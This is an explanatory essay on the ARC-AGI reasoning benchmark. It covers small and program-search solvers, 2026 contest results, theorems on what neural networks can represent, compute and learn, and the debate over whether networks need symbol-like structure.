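CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. For each puzzle it starts from random weights and trains on that puzzle alone, for about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, 34% of its easier training puzzles, and 4% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

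With no other puzzles to learn from, it relies on the principle of minimum description length. Under this principle, the best explanation of some data is the one with the shortest full description, counting both the rule and any corrections needed where the rule fails.

The example puzzle shows why this favours the right rule. Each of its three example outputs has 24 cells with ten possible colours, so listing all 72 cells takes about 239 bits. "Turn the largest shape red" reproduces all three outputs without corrections. "Turn the leftmost shape red" is about as short, but it gets nine cells of the third pair wrong (three yellow and six green). Each correction takes about 8 bits to give a position among 24 cells and a colour, so the nine corrections add about 71 bits.

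CompressARC uses ordinary neural-network training, without writing out rules, to reduce both the amount of information its internal code needs to reproduce a puzzle's grids and the errors that remain. Chollet and colleagues point out that this replaces a search through programs. Gwern had used a similar argument about compression to explain why a huge model should learn to add. CompressARC applies it to a single puzzle, with no large training set.

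Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network of 75 million parameters, about 2,300 times smaller than GPT-3. It solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. Training it from scratch and producing the answers took a little over four hours on one data-centre GPU. It scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, presumably also on the public set. Combining eight such networks raised the scores to about 80% and 22%.

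The network was a by-product of an attempt to build a program that could judge candidate answers for an evolutionary search. The team needed a second model to generate the candidates. The search gave disappointing results, but the generator worked well.

It is an ordinary transformer, the network design behind language models, with several changes for ARC:

- Its vocabulary has 14 tokens, ten for colours and four for structure.
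- Each cell carries its row, its column and the number of its grid, so the network does not lose the two-dimensional layout when it reads the puzzle as a sequence.
- It learns to predict four tokens ahead instead of one, which raised the score from about 70% to 76%.
- Simple hand-written checks discard answers that break a pattern common to all the examples, such as a fixed ratio between input and output size.

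The network receives only one example pair and the new input. In the example puzzle, one pair fits several rules, so the network must have learned the right one in training. It could do so because its training data included the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles, though not the test answers. This amounts to test-time training on all the puzzles at once. The evaluation rules allow this, but the network has to be trained again before it can attempt a new set of puzzles.

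A score like TRM's is possible on a low budget. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports that a small transformer, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a gaming graphics card, scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde also says that every concept needed in the evaluation puzzles appears somewhere in the training puzzles, which helps explain why networks can do so well after seeing only about a thousand puzzles.

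The ARC-AGI-1 scores of all four small networks come from that benchmark's public puzzles, which are easier than its semi-private ones. Cognizant's 76% therefore isn't equivalent to the o3 preview's 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles.

### AlexNot, a program without a network

Six years after Wind's win, Case and Danger returned to program search in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their system, AlexNot, solved 16 of the 120 puzzles (13.33%) in the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2's designers had removed the puzzles that brute-force search could solve, so AlexNot needed a better way of choosing which programs to try.

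It uses an evolutionary search that builds new candidate programs from the best earlier ones. Programs rate higher if they are shorter and make fewer errors, the same trade-off as in CompressARC. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on the Core Knowledge that ARC assumes, suggest which changes to try. In the example puzzle, a detector might find that exactly one shape changes colour in each pair, which would steer the search towards rules for choosing a shape.

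AlexNot takes about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle and costs $0.000035 per puzzle to run. Case and Danger compare its score with those of the leading 2025 entries, and it is slightly above the third-placed entry's 12.64%. But that entry was tested on private puzzles, while AlexNot was tested on public ones, which a system's designers can look at during development.

Because AlexNot processes all 240 hidden contest puzzles in under five minutes, Case and Danger could combine it with NVARC's network within the contest's time limit. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest's public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private puzzles. Case and Danger conclude that neural and symbolic methods work better together than either does alone.

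This is plausible, since ARC Prize had already observed that program search and direct prediction tend to solve different puzzles. But this one score is weak evidence for it. The combination beat the average score of NVARC's network by 2.6 points, which is about three puzzles and only slightly more than the normal variation between runs. Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

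### The 2026 contest

Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with the Fields Model Initiative, a nonprofit research group in Vienna. Their score of 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was almost four times NVARC's score the year before. Faisal reports that three other teams passed 85%. ARC Prize had promised in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* to award the grand prize to the top score whether or not anyone reached 85%, because 2026 was the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest.

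Chen's system used open-source models and ran without internet access on the contest computer, whose memory limits the size of any entry. The computer has four graphics processors with 24 GB of memory each. Even at four bits per parameter, 96 GB holds at most about 190 billion parameters, and a system also needs memory for the text it is working on. So the winning network was probably no larger than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and solved almost none of the easier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

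The contest also allows little computation. Nguyen and Trinh, who entered it, calculated that a 27-billion-parameter reasoning model can generate about 21 million tokens in the 12 hours allowed for all 240 puzzles. The o3 preview used about 57 million tokens per puzzle in its larger setting.

They tested three models on the semi-private puzzles under these limits. The table lists the models' results alongside those of the other systems whose size is known.

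| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-2 | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | None | 13.33% | Public |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 4% | Presumably public |
| TRM | 7 million | about 8% | Public |
| Cognizant's transformer | 75 million | about 17% | Presumably public |
| Network trained from scratch (2026 contest) | 76 million | 35.69% | Semi-private |
| Nguyen and Trinh, retrained NVARC network | 4 billion | 33.06% | Semi-private |
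| Nguyen and Trinh, reasoning model | 27 billion | 44.03% | Semi-private |
| Nguyen and Trinh, larger reasoning model | 125 billion | 56.67% | Semi-private |

Larger systems mostly scored higher, but there are exceptions. AlexNot, which has no trained weights, beat TRM on the same public puzzles. The 76-million-parameter network, which Faisal mentions, slightly outscored a network about 50 times its size on the same semi-private puzzles.

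The last three rows come from one team working under one budget, so they are the closest to a controlled comparison. The method still changes, though, because the 4-billion-parameter network outputs grids directly and the other two reason at length first. Nguyen and Trinh raised the 27-billion-parameter model from 26.81% to 44.03%, mainly by using the twelve hours better. For example, they gave every puzzle a long first attempt before any got a second, and had the model write a program that the software could check against the examples. Moving to the 125-billion-parameter model added less, 12.6 points.

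They even made the largest model smaller to improve its results. It is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many parts of which only a few work on each token, so 6 billion of its parameters are active at a time. Removing about 40% of these parts, along with other memory savings, let it hold 3.6 times as much text in memory and work on more puzzles at once. The choice of parts mattered, and choosing them only by how often the model used them on ARC puzzles lowered its accuracy.

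### What the designers contributed

A network doesn't need to be very large to solve most of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and contest entries on modest hardware can solve most of ARC-AGI-2. These results are strong evidence that ARC doesn't need enormous models, but weaker evidence about how small a general-purpose model could be, because the systems' designers supplied part of the solution.

Wind chose the 142 operations by hand, and Case and Danger chose AlexNot's pattern detectors. The small networks also contain knowledge that people built in, though it is less obvious. Networks trained on recoloured and rotated puzzles learn that particular colours and directions seldom matter. CompressARC needs no such training because Liao and Gu designed the network to treat a recoloured or rotated puzzle the same as the original. Cognizant gives its network coordinates that mark the input as a two-dimensional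 grid.

Chollet's definition of intelligence counts this knowledge as part of what a system starts with, even if it takes up no parameters. But it also favours systems that learn from little experience, and on that criterion the small networks do much better than language models. TRM and Vakde's transformer learned from puzzles alone, and CompressARC from a single puzzle at a time.

The small networks also cannot do anything else. Cognizant's network cannot read a sentence or play an ARC-AGI-3 game, and the company presents it as a specialised system that does not replace large language models. A general model uses some of its parameters for this wider range of tasks, so comparing parameter counts makes the small networks look more efficient than they are.

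Stronger general models seem to benefit less from their designers' knowledge of the task. Tufa Labs won the first interim prize for ARC-AGI-3, which covered entries up to the end of June 2026, with an open 27-billion-parameter model that wrote and ran Python while it played. ARC Prize reports that hand-made tools lowered the model's score, and that the improvements came from better base models and from letting the model see the game as an image. The third-placed team built extra software to propose and compare moves, but its best run had all of it switched off.

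## Theorems about what neural networks can compute and learn

Small networks can solve many ARC puzzles, but people who credit scale often cite theorems that supposedly prove that a large enough neural network can do everything. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) hold that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, and they treat such theorems as part of the main theoretical reply to their view.

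The popular claim merges four statements that need separate proofs.

| Statement | For the example puzzle | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Some network represents the function | Some setting of the weights turns the largest shape red in every grid of a given size | Proved, but the network may be impossibly large |
| Some network carries out the computation | Some network follows the procedure for finding the largest shape, however large the grid | Proved for networks with unlimited steps and memory; very probably false for a transformer that answers in one pass |
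| Training finds that network | Practice on many puzzles produces the right weights | False for all tasks at once; a question for experiment on any particular kind of task |
| The trained network infers a new rule from a few examples | Three pairs lead it to "largest" and not "leftmost" | A question for experiment |

The claim is false as worded. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. Neural networks run as programs on computers, so no network can decide this either. ARC puzzles don't require solving problems like this, so the four statements matter more for ARC than the word "everything".

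### Representing a function

The universal approximation theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies a fixed function σ to the result. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units:

```
network(x) = c1·σ(a1·x + b1) + ... + ck·σ(ak·x + bk)
```

Here x is the list of input numbers, each a is a list of weights, each b and c is a single number, and k is the number of hidden units. If σ is continuous and not a polynomial, then for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region of inputs, and any error ε greater than zero, there are a k and weights that keep network(x) within ε of f(x) everywhere in the region. George Cybenko proved this for S-shaped functions σ in 1989. Kurt Hornik showed in 1991 that networks get this power from their layered structure, not from the particular choice of σ.

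A small case is exclusive-or, the function that outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. No weighted sum of the inputs can compute it without a hidden layer. For any such sum, the outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) add up to the same total as the outputs for (0,1) and (1,0), but exclusive-or needs totals of 0 and 2. Two hidden units solve the problem when σ(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise:

```
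output = σ(x1 + x2) − 2·σ(x1 + x2 − 1)
```

| x1, x2 | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A hidden layer can also store any finite table of ARC grids and their answers. A grid of 35 cells can be coded as 350 numbers, one for each combination of cell and colour, with a 1 where the cell has that colour and a 0 elsewhere. To recognise one grid, a hidden unit adds up the 35 numbers that equal 1 in that grid and subtracts 34. The result is 1 for that grid and zero or less for every other, so after σ the unit responds only to that grid. The unit's output weights are set to produce the stored answer. Each stored grid needs one unit, so a thousand units can reproduce a thousand answers exactly.

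If one cell of a stored grid changes, this network outputs only zeros. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it takes the function as given. It guarantees a network for "turn the largest shape red", another for "turn the leftmost shape red", and a third that reproduces the first two outputs of the example puzzle and paints every other grid green. All three fit the first two pairs, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them.

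A defender of the claim can instead choose a function that takes a whole puzzle (the worked examples plus the test grid) and returns the answer. ARC-AGI-1 has ten colours and grids of at most 30 × 30, so for any fixed number of examples there are only finitely many possible puzzles. A single network therefore exists that answers all of them correctly, including those that nobody has written yet. A large enough network can solve ARC in this sense, as could a printed answer book. But the table method needs one hidden unit per puzzle, and there are 10^900 different grids of the largest size alone. The theorem doesn't show how to find a network of practical size.

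Landgrebe and Smith reject the appeal to these theorems for a different reason. They argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that intelligence has to work in open-ended environments where past samples are a poor guide to the future. Whether or not they are right about general intelligence, their argument has little bearing on ARC's static puzzles, which are finite and have fixed answers.

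### Carrying out a computation

A table works only for inputs of a fixed size, but a program that finds the largest shape works on a grid of any size. The standard model of a program is the Turing machine, which has a finite list of internal states and an unlimited tape of symbols. At each step it reads one symbol, writes another, moves one place along the tape and changes its state according to a fixed list of instructions. A system that can imitate every Turing machine is called "Turing-complete" and can run any program.

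Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the early 1990s that some recurrent networks, which feed their output back in as input, are Turing-complete. Such a network can store an unlimited list of 0s and 1s in a single number s, as follows:

```
add a 0:            s becomes s/4 + 1/4
add a 1:            s becomes s/4 + 3/4
read the last item: 4s − 2, with negative results set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1
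```

Starting from s = 0, adding a 1 gives 3/4, and adding a 0 then gives 7/16. Reading the last item gives 4 × 7/16 − 2 = −1/4, which becomes 0, the item added last. A similar formula removes the last item. Two such lists can simulate a tape.

Each new item needs two more binary digits of precision. An ordinary 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, enough for about 26 items, so the proof depends on unlimited precision. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) reasonably call these networks "highly idealised" in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*.

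*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) credits Jorge Pérez and colleagues with the first formal proof that the transformer design is Turing-complete. Their theorem also needed idealisations. Kolaitis and Sengupta's *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists it among results that assume numbers of arbitrary precision and an unlimited chain of thought. The theorem also assumes "hard" attention. Attention is how a transformer draws on earlier tokens, and hard attention uses only the best-matching ones. Real models use "softmax" attention, which gives every token some weight.

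Later theorems removed most of these idealisations. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for softmax attention, in a form that lets a network handle inputs longer than those it was trained on. For arbitrary inputs, the construction requires the network to represent the distance between two tokens as well as the position of each. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) replaces high precision with a larger network. The network's weights take only three values, and it writes about one token per step of the simulated machine. The number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a network for a million steps needs roughly twice as many layers as one for a thousand.

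*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) gives a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In its construction, one pass through the transformer performs one step of the simulated machine, and a loop outside the network repeats the pass. ARC-AGI-3 harnesses likewise call a model again after each move.

All of these proofs assume unlimited steps. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that a real transformer is not Turing-complete even with a chain of thought, because it can attend to only a limited amount of text. At one token per step, a model with room for 256,000 tokens can simulate a machine for at most 256,000 steps before it has to discard or summarise some of the text. But laptops also have finite memory, and this does not stop them from computing. The assumption is harmless for ARC as long as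 the puzzles fit comfortably in the available space.

### Answering in one pass

A transformer that writes its answer immediately has only a fixed number of layers to compute each token, which restricts it more severely than finite memory does. Theorists measure this restriction by comparing transformers with circuits of simple logic gates whose depth does not grow with the length of the input.

The class AC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, if the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. The class TC0 also allows "majority" gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results for transformers without a chain of thought:

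- If the numbers inside the network have a fixed precision, the transformer can solve only problems in AC0.
- If the precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, it can solve only problems in TC0.

AC0 circuits provably cannot compute majority, which means deciding whether a list of bits has more 1s than 0s. Comparing the sizes of two shapes is at least as hard, because a puzzle designer can give one shape an extra cell for every 1 in the list and the other an extra cell for every 0. So a transformer of fixed depth and fixed precision cannot apply "turn the largest shape red" in one pass to grids of every size.

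With higher precision the network can count, but it still has trouble with long sequences of steps in which each depends on the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, list three tasks it cannot do: following a finite-state machine (a device whose next state depends on its current state and the next input), finding a route through a network of one-way links, and solving systems of linear equations. Chollet's puzzle about a line that rebounds off an obstacle is similar, since the line's next cell depends on its current position and direction.

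These three limits rest on unproved but widely accepted conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has ruled out that TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. If it did, the limits would not hold.

Intermediate tokens lift the limits because the model can use its earlier output as input. Merrill and Sabharwal calculated how much computational power chains of different lengths add for an input of n tokens.

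| Intermediate tokens | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| About log n | Little or nothing more; they found no concrete problem that it helps with |
| About n | Following any finite-state machine |
| About n² | Finding a route through one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

To prove this, they showed that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The network has no tape, so it works out the symbol at the current position from its earlier tokens. Suppose the machine writes A at position 0 and moves right, then writes B at position 1 and moves left. The moves add up to zero, so the machine is back at position 0. The last symbol it wrote there was A, so it now reads A.

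This construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network. These changes are not needed for the upper limits on what a chain of a given length can achieve.

A chain of thought also lets a network with few layers solve step-by-step problems that would otherwise need many more layers, as Li and colleagues showed in work summarised in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). Scaling up pretraining increased depth much less than size. GPT-3 has 117 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2 but only twice as many layers (96 against 48). Most of the added parameters therefore gave little help to a model that answered directly on problems requiring long sequences of dependent steps. This may be one reason why base models improved so little on ARC while models trained to reason at length improved a great deal.

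The theorems don't prove that ARC needs a chain of thought, though. They concern inputs of unlimited length, and a 30 × 30 grid has only 900 cells, which a network of fixed depth can handle if it is wide enough. Cognizant's small transformer solved most of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without writing any reasoning. The output cells it had already written may have served as intermediate steps, but only in the order it had to write them.

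### Training and the no-free-lunch theorem

Exclusive-or also shows how training can miss the right function. Suppose a learner receives three of the four rows, with outputs 0 for (0,0) and 1 for both (0,1) and (1,0). Both exclusive-or and ordinary "or" fit these rows, but for (1,1) exclusive-or outputs 0 and "or" outputs 1. If both functions are equally likely, every learner is right half the time on the missing row, whatever its size or training method.

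David Wolpert proved the general no-free-lunch theorem in 1996. He showed that every learner averages exactly 50% accuracy on unseen inputs across all possible ways of assigning two labels to the inputs. A related theorem, which Goldblum and colleagues also describe, states that for every learner there is a task on which it does badly and some other learner does perfectly. So no network, however large, can learn every task from examples.

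If all possible rules were equally likely, a solver could only guess the answers to ARC puzzles. After two pairs of the example puzzle, the third output could be any arrangement of ten colours in 24 cells, which makes 10^24 possibilities even if the solver knows the grid's size. For each arrangement, some function fits the first two pairs and produces that arrangement as the third output. People solve the puzzle because they consider almost none of these functions.

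Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks are also biased toward simple functions, and that this bias suits real problems. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Almost all random data has no short program. The chance that a random string of bits has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself is at most about one in 500,000. Wolpert's average therefore consists almost entirely of patternless tasks that no one could learn. By contrast, Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of several real image collections and tables far below the length expected for random labels.

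They also tested whether language models assign higher probability to simple sequences. They generated number sequences from arithmetic formulas of different lengths, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability that GPT-3 models gave to each. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas became more complex. The 175-billion-parameter model had a stronger bias towards simple sequences than much smaller versions. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights produced simpler sequences than chance would, and pretraining strengthened this bias.

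The size comparison supports Gwern's idea that larger models would favour general rules over memorised ones. But Goldblum and colleagues tested arithmetic sequences, not grid puzzles, and they warn that transformers often learn shortcuts that fail on new cases.

A preference for simplicity would remove most of the wrong rules in the example puzzle. One formal version, Solomonoff induction, halves a rule's weight for each extra bit in its description. Suppose "leftmost" and "largest" take 20 bits each. A rule that lists the first two outputs cell by cell takes about 159 bits, so its weight is about 10^42 times smaller. But this preference cannot distinguish between the two short rules, and in the exclusive-or example, a learner that preferred "or" as the simpler function would be wrong.

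How simple a rule is depends on the language that describes it. "Turn the largest shape red" is short in a language with a word for "shape", but longer in one with only cells and coordinates, where the description must also include how to group the cells into shapes and count them. Changing the language alters every description length by at most a fixed amount. That difference hardly matters when there are a million examples, but it can outweigh the evidence when there are only three. A network therefore needs a preference for rules that are simple in terms of objects, numbers and symmetry, as Chollet's list of Core Knowledge implies.

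### A few examples instead of many

Theorems that guarantee successful learning usually need far more examples than an ARC puzzle provides. Goldblum and colleagues use this bound, which holds except with probability δ:

```
error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √( (L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )
```

L is the length of the rule in bits and n is the number of examples. For a 20-bit rule, three examples and δ = 5%, the square root is about 1.7. This allows an error rate of 170%, so the bound guarantees nothing. Bringing the square root down to 10% would take about 840 examples. A tighter bound, which applies to rules that fit every example, still needs about 170 examples to guarantee an error rate of 10%.

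People and models can manage with three examples partly because a puzzle's designer chooses examples that rule out the likely mistakes, whereas the formula assumes random examples. People and models also start with far better guesses about which rules are likely.

The formula can also apply when each example is a whole puzzle. A network that has learned to infer rules from thousands of puzzles should then succeed on new puzzles from the same source. ARC's designers tried to limit this kind of transfer, and Nguyen and Trinh saw no gain from synthetic puzzles, which suggests that the source matters a great deal. No theorem establishes how far a real network's skill extends beyond its training puzzles.

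Some theorems cover training, such as those in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025). But these proofs have to specify the task and the training procedure, and nobody has a mathematical description of "all ARC-like puzzles."

### Is human-like cognition too hard to learn?

Van Rooij and colleagues (2024) claimed to have proved that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable, meaning that the time or data needed grows impractically fast as situations become more complex. They grant for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation.

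They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program below a certain size that, slightly more often than chance, responds as a human might. For instance, if people would do 2 of 100 possible things in a situation, chance is 2%, and her program has to do only slightly better. Her method needs to succeed only some of the time.

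The proof shows that a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, a solver gets samples of strings, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the solver has to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable. The argument goes as follows:

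1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem and give its samples to the method, as if the strings were situations and the labels were human responses.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.
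5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so no such learning method exists.

They conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in a vast number of situations. They extend the conclusion to individual abilities such as reasoning and making analogies, which ARC tests.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) objects to the second step. He explains that a method that learns from human behaviour need not work on the samples of an arbitrary Perfect-vs-Chance problem, because human behaviour has a great deal of structure. A person playing chess, for example, makes legal moves. The proof covers only methods that can learn from any data that a computer can generate efficiently, and it was already well known that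 no method can do this.

Guerzhoy also shows that every step of the proof still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The proof would then show that no network can learn to classify those photographs, though networks have done so since 2012. It would even apply to deciding whether an image is brighter than a certain level.

Dr. Ingenia's task is simpler than the real one in some ways but harder in another, because it allows any data at all. Van Rooij and colleagues treat it as only a simplification, and so conclude that the real task must be at least as hard. Giving her perfect data does not fix this mistake, which resembles the misuse of the no-free-lunch theorem. Both arguments apply a result about all possible tasks to one particular task.

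One could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can follow arbitrary algorithms, so human behaviour includes some outputs that are very hard to learn. Guerzhoy replies that people carry out long algorithms with pen and paper, so learning may become much easier if the data includes their written steps, and the task is no longer a natural one if it doesn't. He doesn't claim to have proved that learning human-like cognition is feasible, which remains an open question.

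The original conclusion still has supporters. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) says the theorem makes it "mathematically impossible" to recreate human-like cognition. This goes further than the theorem does, since an intractable search can still succeed given enough time. Van Rooij and Guest returned to the subject in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article on what could go wrong when psychologists adopt AI. According to Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, they maintain that research on AI models can never adequately replace understanding human thought.

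ARC scores cannot completely refute this position, because a system could solve every puzzle and still make different mistakes than people do on other tasks. But the best models now score far above the average person on ARC-AGI-2, which is evidence against treating the theorem as a limit on performance.

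## The argument that networks need symbol-like entities

Many people who doubted that scaling would solve ARC thought that ordinary neural networks do not learn symbols, meaning roles like "the largest shape" that different objects can fill. This argument is several decades older than ARC.

### Systematic thought

In the 1980s, some researchers built small neural networks as models of the mind, an approach called connectionism. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn objected in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), pointing out that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John".

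Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted the way native speakers know a language with learning one from an enormous phrase book. A traveller could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and still have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers do not have such gaps, a property Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. They were prepared to bet that most animals have it too. They expected that an animal that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle could also learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square.

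Their argument runs as follows:

1. The ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think certain related thoughts.
2. The best explanation is that thoughts have parts. The two thoughts about John and the girl use the same parts in a different arrangement.
3. Connectionist networks do not have such parts. A network might have one unit for "John as the lover" and another for "John as the beloved", but these units are no more closely related than either is to a unit for "has a handle".
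4. A network might still happen to handle both sentences, but nothing in its design would explain why people always can. The mind is therefore not a connectionist network at the level of thoughts.

The same reasoning applies to ARC. A solver that can turn the largest shape red and the leftmost shape blue should also be able to turn the largest shape blue. If it learned each rule as a single unit, it would have to learn this third rule separately.

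Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could think systematically by implementing a symbol system, much as transistors implement a word processor. They held that the symbols would then explain the network's behaviour. A network that solves ARC therefore refutes their argument only if it has no symbol-like structure inside.

### Rules with slots

Gary Marcus, who later bet against Alexander on symbol manipulation, made the argument testable by distinguishing rules over variables from rules about particular items. "The last syllable repeats the first" is a rule over variables, because any syllables can fill the two slots. "*Ti* often follows *ga*" is a rule about two particular syllables and doesn't apply to others.

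In 1999, Marcus and his colleagues reported in *Science* on an experiment with seven-month-old infants. One group listened for two minutes to three-syllable sentences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga". Another group heard the pattern ABB, as in "ga ti ti". The researchers then played both groups sentences made of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". The infants attended longer to the pattern they had not heard. Because the syllables were new, knowing which syllable tends to follow which could not have helped. Marcus concluded that the infants had learned a rule with slots that new syllables could fill.

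He also showed that simple networks failed at an even easier rule, copying the input. He trained them to copy binary numbers but used only even numbers, which end in 0. A person who saw 1010 copied as 1010 and 0110 as 0110 would copy 1111 as 1111. The networks tended to answer 1110. The standard training rule explains why:

```
change in a weight = learning rate × error signal of the receiving unit × value of the sending unit
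```

The last input digit was 0 in every training example, so the weights leading from it never changed, and the last output unit learned to produce 0 every time. Other output units had learned to copy their digits, but each unit has its own weights, so this did not help the last one.

A transformer applies the same weights at every position, which removes this cause of failure, but it can still learn to treat the last position differently.

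Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman replied that a simple network could reproduce the infants' result if they first trained it to tell whether successive syllables were the same. Marcus answered that this training signal had supplied the rule. Researchers now disagree in a similar way about how much of ARC's solution large models have already learned from their training data.

### Binding

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, argued that neural networks generalize poorly because they cannot combine information flexibly. In their account, an ordinary network's architecture and weights largely determine how information flows through it, and both are fixed after training, so the network cannot regroup information to suit a new situation.

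They divided the problem into three tasks, which the test grid of the example puzzle illustrates.

| Task | What it involves | In the test grid |
|---|---|---|
| Segregation | Dividing raw input into objects | Grouping 35 cells into a yellow, a green and a blue shape on a black background |
| Representation | Keeping each object's properties together and apart from those of other objects | Yellow has two cells, green has six and blue has three |
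| Composition | Relating the objects and drawing new conclusions from them | Green is the largest, so it turns red |

Representation is harder than it looks. Suppose a network has one unit for each colour and each shape, and it sees a red apple and a green pear. The units for red, green, apple and pear all switch on, which is also what happens for a green apple and a red pear. Researchers call this the superposition catastrophe. In the second pair of the example puzzle, a yellow block of six cells and a blue bar of three would cause the same confusion:

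```
(yellow + six cells) + (blue + three cells) = (yellow + three cells) + (blue + six cells)
```

A network that records only this sum cannot tell which shape to recolour.

The solver also seems to need a role that any shape can fill. Without one, it would learn three unrelated facts from the three pairs, about a blue block, a yellow block and a green block, each in a particular place. None of these facts would apply to the irregular green shape in the middle of the test grid.

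A solver does not need to represent objects to get the example puzzle right, though, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it does. Every shape in a grid has its own colour, so the rule "turn the most common colour red, ignoring black" gives the right answer on all three pairs and on the test grid. This rule has a slot for a colour but treats the grid as loose cells. It would fail on a grid with two green shapes of four cells each and one blue shape of six, because it would recolour both green shapes instead of the larger blue one.

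### Three versions of the claim

The claim that networks need symbols can mean that developers must build symbols into the network, that an outside program must supply them, or that the network must learn them during training. ARC scores provide different evidence for or against each of these versions.

Under the built-in version, developers have to design the network with special places for objects or variables. Marcus has long argued for innate machinery of this kind. Greff and colleagues more mildly wanted developers to give networks tendencies that make symbols easier to learn, and mentioned attention and memory as partial successes. Transformers already have attention, which gives them some of the flexible routing that Greff and colleagues found missing in ordinary networks, because it depends on the content of the tokens. The developers of the highest-scoring models have not published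 their full designs, but nothing they have published includes a module for objects.

In the outside-program version, a network might turn the grid into a list of shapes and leave the reasoning to ordinary software. It might also suggest programs for the software to try, as in the design Chollet expected to win. Greff and colleagues objected that such hybrids need engineering for each kind of task and that their two halves must pass information through a rigid interface. General-purpose models now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 by writing out a chain of thought, so this version is no longer plausible as a claim about what ARC's static puzzles require. The words in a chain of thought are symbols outside the network's weights, as defenders of this version could point out, but the network itself writes and interprets them.

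In the remaining version of the argument, an ordinary network can learn the symbol-like entities it needs. Greff and colleagues thought it was enough for a network to behave as an "emergent symbol manipulator", as the brain does. High scores are consistent with this version but cannot confirm it, because a model might reach the same answers some other way. Confirming it requires examining how the networks work internally.

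Believers in scaling could accept this last version, since Gwern expected sophisticated abilities to emerge from training on enough varied data. Greff and colleagues disagreed with that expectation because they regarded networks' persistent failures as evidence that symbolic processing does not arise simply as a by-product of learning.

### Connectionist replies

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, answered Fodor and Pylyshyn in 1990 with tensor products, a way to store roles and the things that fill them as numbers. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain the method and report signs of this role-filler structure in seven language models.

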